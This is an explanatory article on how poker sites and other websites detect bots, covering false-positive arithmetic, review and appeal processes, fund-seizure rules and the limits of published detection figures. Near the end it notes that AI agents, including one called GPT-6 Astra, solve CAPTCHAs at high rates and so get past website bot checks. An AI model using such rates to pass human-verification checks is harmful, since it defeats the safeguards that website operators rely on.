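| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 30% | 1% | 27,000 | 700 | 97% |

In the first row, a site that banned every flagged account would ban more people than bots. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would mostly solve this problem, even if the site caught no more bots.

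The last row is closer to conditions on some websites, where automated visits are common. Nearly all the flags are correct, but the detector is no more accurate than in the first row. It still flags one person in a hundred, and a website that blocks every flagged visit turns away 700 people. An operator who looks only at the share of correct flags could easily overlook these people.

False positives also accumulate when a poker site repeats a test. If the site runs it every month and the errors are independent, a 1 percent false positive rate means that about 11 percent of honest regulars will be flagged at least once over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). If the errors tend to fall on the same players, fewer people are flagged, but they are flagged repeatedly.

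How sure a site should be before it bans an account depends on the harm of each mistake. If a wrongful ban does harm *W*, leaving a bot at the tables does harm *B*, and the account is a bot with probability *p*, banning does less harm on average when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *B*).

If a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed bot, the site should be at least 95 percent sure that an account is a bot before banning it. It can act on much weaker evidence if the action is mild and reversible, such as holding a withdrawal for a day.

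### Human review

Flags also take up employees' time. Card Player reports that PokerStars had 65 people working on game integrity in 2018, when 1.86 million people played there for real money in a single quarter. A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would have given each employee about 280 innocent people to investigate that quarter, on top of the real cheats.

WPT Global described its review process in a 2024 interview, *An Inside Look on How WPT Global and A5 Labs Ensure Game Integrity*. A5 Labs supplies the site's software and detection tools. After an alert or a player's report, one of about 50 staff gathers evidence and passes the case to a more senior manager, often a former professional player. The manager can reject the case, contact or warn the player, or lock the account. At least two managers must review a case before the site closes an account or confiscates money. When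 the site locks an account, it contacts the player, who can appeal and explain the evidence.

A second manager can catch a careless mistake, but two managers looking at the same misleading timing data may well draw the same wrong conclusion. Suppose reviewers confirm 95 percent of the bots and clear 90 percent of the people in the first row of the table. The site would then ban 855 bots and 99 people, so about one ban in ten would still be wrong.

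Collecting new evidence can help more than asking for another opinion. When partypoker suspects a player of using real-time assistance, it may ask them to play on video, on a live stream or at its office, and compare their decisions with those in their earlier hands. According to *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?*, the site once sent two employees to a player's house for a week so that one of them was there whenever the player played. A week of supervised play gives a much better sample than a two-hour session, but no site could afford to do this for hundreds of accounts.

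### Seizing the money

A poker site can take money from a banned player, which makes a mistake more serious than a closed account on most websites. The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Administrative Clarification Regarding Player Funds Confiscations* (2024) sets out what an operator must do before it seizes money over fraud or illegal activity:

1. The operator investigates, then files a fraud report and a notice that it intends to confiscate the money.
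2. It waits 30 days in case the state police ask it to stop.
3. It tells the player by post and email how much it plans to take and how to challenge the decision. The player has 30 days to appeal to the board.
4. It can take the money 45 days after that notice.

The whole process takes at least 75 days. The operator may take only winnings and must return deposits, although it can subtract earlier withdrawals from the deposits it owes:

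amount it can seize = balance − (deposits − earlier withdrawals).

A player with a $10,000 balance who deposited $4,000 and never withdrew anything can lose at most $6,000. If the same player had already withdrawn $2,000, the limit would be $8,000. If withdrawals exceed deposits, the limit is the whole balance. The limit protects the deposits of a wrongly accused player, but gives little protection to a bot operator who has already withdrawn more than they put in.

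If a cheat has already moved the money elsewhere, the site needs outside help. According to *GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident* (Walsh, 2026), GGPoker traced the funds to a cryptocurrency wallet after the malware scandal and asked the exchange Coinbase to restrict the account where it believed the money had gone. GGPoker also reported the wallet to law enforcement.

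### Refunds and appeals

Refunds are often small because a site divides the seized money among many opponents. For 2023, 888poker refunded $362,893 to 4,068 players, an average of $89 each. Refunds can also be slow. According to Brzozowski, a WPT Global representative said in 2025 that they usually took three months or more.

Customers seldom learn how a site calculated their refunds. Winning Poker Network, which includes Americas Cardroom, was unusually open in April 2019. It published the names of eight disabled accounts, the players it had refunded and the amount each received (ACR Rep, 2019, *Important annoucnement from WPN*). Players could check whether those accounts had been at their tables and whether their refunds looked right. But publishing account names does more damage if the site has made a mistake.

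A ban can also extend to other events. GGPoker closed 31 accounts in a joint investigation with the solver company GTO Wizard, and its integrity ambassador said it planned to bar those players from the World Series of Poker too, according to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*. GGPoker had not officially announced such a policy. A professional barred from the main live tournaments would lose much more than the balance in an online account, so the site would need stronger evidence.

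Ontario has some of the clearest public rules on how sites must handle these cases. Under the standards of its regulator, AGCO, operators must tell players that bots are forbidden and that using one counts as cheating. Operators must also:

- investigate players' complaints about cheating
- record the reason and evidence for every suspension that follows an investigation
- explain their policies on suspensions and recovered money to anyone who asks
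- tell the regulator about intentional cheating
- monitor how well their own policies work

A separate standard requires operators to handle disputes in a timely, fair and transparent way. These rules give an investigator something to examine later. But they set no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate, and they don't explicitly require a site to show accused players the evidence.

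The regulator also can't overturn a seizure. AGCO's *Internet gaming complaints* tells players to complain to the site first, which may take up to 90 days to decide. If the site broke the rules, AGCO can warn, fine or suspend it, but can't make it return anyone's money. A complex review takes three to six months or longer, and AGCO may not be able to share confidential details of the result. A player who still disagrees may need a lawyer, which makes little sense for a balance of a few hundred dollars.

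Gibraltar's system can give players somewhat more recourse. Some operators there use an independent adjudicator, whose decision usually binds the operator but not the customer, according to the Government of Gibraltar's *Gambling Commissioner's advice to complainants*.

### Counting the bots that nobody found

Published figures are little help in judging how often sites are right. In 2018, according to Card Player, PokerStars reported that its systems had detected 89 percent of the bots it eventually confirmed "proactively", presumably without waiting for a player's report. It gave a similar figure, 89.9 percent, for collusion cases. Three years earlier, a ring of bots had won an estimated $1.5 million at PokerStars' low-stakes tables for Omaha, a variant with four hole cards. Such a ring doesn't lower the detection rate while it stays hidden, because the rate counts only confirmed bots.

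The figure can improve when detection gets worse. Suppose a site's systems find 890 bots and players report another 110, so the systems account for 89 percent of the bots caught. If players then lose access to hand histories and report only 10, the figure rises to 98.9 percent, although 100 more bots are still playing.

Newer figures have the same problem:

| Company and period | What it disclosed | What is missing |
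| --- | --- | --- |
| 888poker, 2023 | 161 accounts blocked | Bots it missed and people it wrongly blocked |
| WPT Global, 2024 | Automated systems found over 99% of issues | The number of issues and how many involved bots |
| GGPoker, 2025 | 31 accounts closed with GTO Wizard | How many accounts it investigated |
| QQPK, October 2026 | 724 accounts banned in a first sweep | How many bots remained |

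Nobody can say whether blocking 161 accounts is a good result without knowing how many bots there were. If 888poker had 180 cheating accounts that year, it caught 89 percent of them, but if it had 1,610, it caught 10 percent. Large numbers are no easier to interpret. Rozovsky reports in *Fair Play Update* that Chess.com closed 136,000 accounts for cheating in December 2025 alone. That could reflect good detection, widespread cheating or both.

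WPT Global's 99 percent figure may mostly reflect issues other than bots. John Andress of A5 Labs said in the same interview that policy violations, such as using software to hide one's location, were more common than cheating. Suppose a site has 9,800 violations that software finds easily and 200 bots. If players had to report 90 of the bots, automated systems would still have found 99.1 percent of the 10,000 issues, but only 55 percent of the bots.

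Alex Scott, then WPT Global's president, said the site judged its security team by whether cheats made money and could withdraw it. This is sensible, because paying a team by the number of bans would encourage careless bans. But this measure, too, covers only the cheats the site has identified.

A site could estimate how many bots it misses with a method that biologists use to count animals. If its systems find *n*₁ bots, players independently find *n*₂, and *m* bots are on both lists, the total is roughly

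*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If the systems find 160 bots and players find 50, with 40 on both lists, there are about 200 bots and the systems have caught 80 percent. But obvious bots are likely to be on both lists, so the real total is probably higher. The site could measure false positives by running its detector on players it has watched in person.

### Project BOT

A company may not know how well a detector will work until it has nearly finished building it. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes seven machine learning projects, including Project BOT, which tried to identify poker bots and quickly lock their accounts. Two or three consultants worked with one or two experts from the company. They had good data, including play statistics, network addresses, hardware fingerprints, and click timing.

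The company cancelled the project before it was finished, despite promising results. Arpteg and colleagues attribute this to the "unpredictability of efficiency of the finished product", which probably refers to how well it would detect bots. They also write that the business owners grew impatient because the developers couldn't estimate how much more time and money they needed. The developers thought the work had gone quite well, but the paper gives no accuracy figures, so it's impossible to tell whether the company gave up too early.

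The owners' doubts were reasonable in one respect. If a team tests a detector on 20 confirmed bots and catches 18, the measured detection rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Confirmed bots are also the ones that older methods caught, so the test may be a poor guide to how well the detector catches new ones. Arpteg and colleagues warn more generally that a small test sample rarely covers every unusual case, and that a threshold can stop working as behaviour changes.

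### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Sites have a good reason to keep their methods secret, as the case of Matt Mazur's bot showed. PokerStars closed his account with a notice, which Mazur reproduces in *Poker Bots*, that quoted the rule against automatic players but didn't name the test that had caught him.

The Government of Gibraltar warns customers that an operator often may not explain a suspension, because doing so could affect the investigation, which can take six to eight weeks or longer. It also acknowledges that "innocent but unusual actions" sometimes trigger security alerts. An innocent player who doesn't know what looked suspicious can't explain it, even if the cause was only a keyboard shortcut.

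Keeping results secret is harder to justify. A site could publish how many bans it reversed on appeal, or how often its detector flagged verified people, without revealing what the detector measures. Scott said that because WPT Global shared a player pool with other operators, it couldn't yet publish how many accounts it had closed or how much it had refunded, but that it was working on a way to do so.

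A year later, one of its customers had difficulty getting such information even about accounts he had reported himself. Brzozowski recounts that this forum user identified more than 130 suspected bots and received about $3.85 for each, or around $500, but no refund of his own losses. After months without clear answers about how many accounts the site had banned or when refunds would come, he published his story. WPT Global then confirmed that it had banned bots. Andress had said in 2024 that detailed reports from players were usually right, so the site had good reason to treat players like him better.

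Some sites also limit the records that players would need to find bots. At partypoker, players can download only their own hands, a day late and with their opponents' names removed. The site introduced this around 2019 because some players were using other people's hand histories to build profiles of opponents and exploit them. The change protects weaker players, but it also prevents customers from following a suspicious account from one session to the next. Juha Pasanen, who runs partypoker's integrity team, started out as a professional player who noticed groups of accounts with nearly identical styles and reported them to poker sites, which partypoker's customers would now find much harder to do.

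Outside auditors could check a site's results without making its methods public, but existing audits mostly test the games themselves. Great Britain requires approved companies to test poker games before launch and audit them every year, according to *Poker Sites UK*, the Gambling Commission's reply to an information request. The annual audit reviews updates to games and monitors how much they pay back to players. A site can deal cards fairly and still have hundreds of bots at its tables. The requester also pointed out that auditors had missed the superuser cheating at UltimateBet.

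The Gambling Commission's *RTS 11* requires operators to monitor how well their measures against cheating work and to explain their policy on recovered money, but it doesn't require them to publish what they find. An auditor could run an operator's detector on a mix of known bots and verified people, and publish only how often it misses bots and how often it wrongly flags people.

### GGPoker's measures of October 2026

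GGPoker's ban on third-party software, announced on October 15, raises the same conflict between security and outside scrutiny. GGPoker argues that other programs can access game data, interact with tables or automate actions, and that it can't see how they handle that data. The recent malware attack supports this argument, because it shows that a tool can give an attacker access even if it wasn't designed for cheating. The attack reached players through their table-management tools, as Tupikova (2026) explains in *Malware in Jurojin and IntuitiveTables Updates Exposed High-Stakes Hole Cards*.

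The ban still allows general window managers such as PowerToys, according to Miller. Developers can get off GGPoker's warning list by removing all compatibility with its network. WPT Global already had similarly strict rules in 2024.

Players who ignore the automated warnings risk a ban, but in *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban*, Patrickson found no penalty scale or appeal route in GGPoker's announcement. A warning before any penalty is a useful safeguard because it gives someone who forgot to close a tracker the chance to do so.

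GGPoker also added four optional security features:

| Feature | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Screen Guard | Hides tables and cards from screenshots and remote viewing |
| Connection Monitor | Warns about programs with suspicious connections |
| Allowed Processes | Lets players mark programs they trust |
| DNS Check | Looks for signs that someone has redirected the player's internet traffic |

These features can make stealing cards harder, but they work only while the client is open and don't remove malware from the computer.

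Also on October 15, GGPoker announced the test that compares a player's decisions with opponents' hidden cards. According to Walsh, GGPoker said the test had identified past cases. This is encouraging, but GGPoker knew about those cases when it designed the test, and it didn't say how many there were. Even if the test had caught ten out of ten new cases, its true detection rate could be as low as about 74 percent (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). GGPoker also didn't say how many honest players would fail the test, and fewer outsiders will be able to check if the ban makes hand histories harder to collect.

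### What a blocked website visitor can do

Websites that block suspected AI agents generally offer fewer safeguards than a regulated poker site. Many blocked visitors have no account or balance, so there is often no case for an employee to review:

| Safeguard | Regulated poker site | Website that blocks a suspected agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Usually the rule, seldom the evidence | Sometimes the rule, as in Amazon's message to users of Muse |
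| Second check | Human review, sometimes supervised play | Usually another automated test, such as a CAPTCHA or Google's QR code |
| Appeal | To the site, with a regulator that takes complaints | Customer service, if the visitor can reach it |
| Records of the decision | Required in Ontario | Usually up to the website |

An automated second check is fast and cheap, but agents can pass it too. In the example with 30 percent automated traffic, the detector flags 27,000 agents and 700 people. Suppose the website gives them all a puzzle that 94 percent of people and 74 percent of agents solve. Those are roughly the rates at which the researchers and GPT-6 Astra solved the spatial CAPTCHAs. The number of people blocked falls from 700 to 42, but about 20,000 agents get in. The people still blocked may include many who can't see the puzzle or use a mouse, and who most need another way to appeal.

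Survey platforms could offer more, because their respondents have accounts and receive payment. A platform could tell people why it rejected an answer and let them appeal before it withholds payment. Reviewing a disputed $1 survey by hand would probably cost more than paying for it, so a platform could pay the respondent, leave the answer out of the data and investigate only accounts that repeatedly fail its checks.
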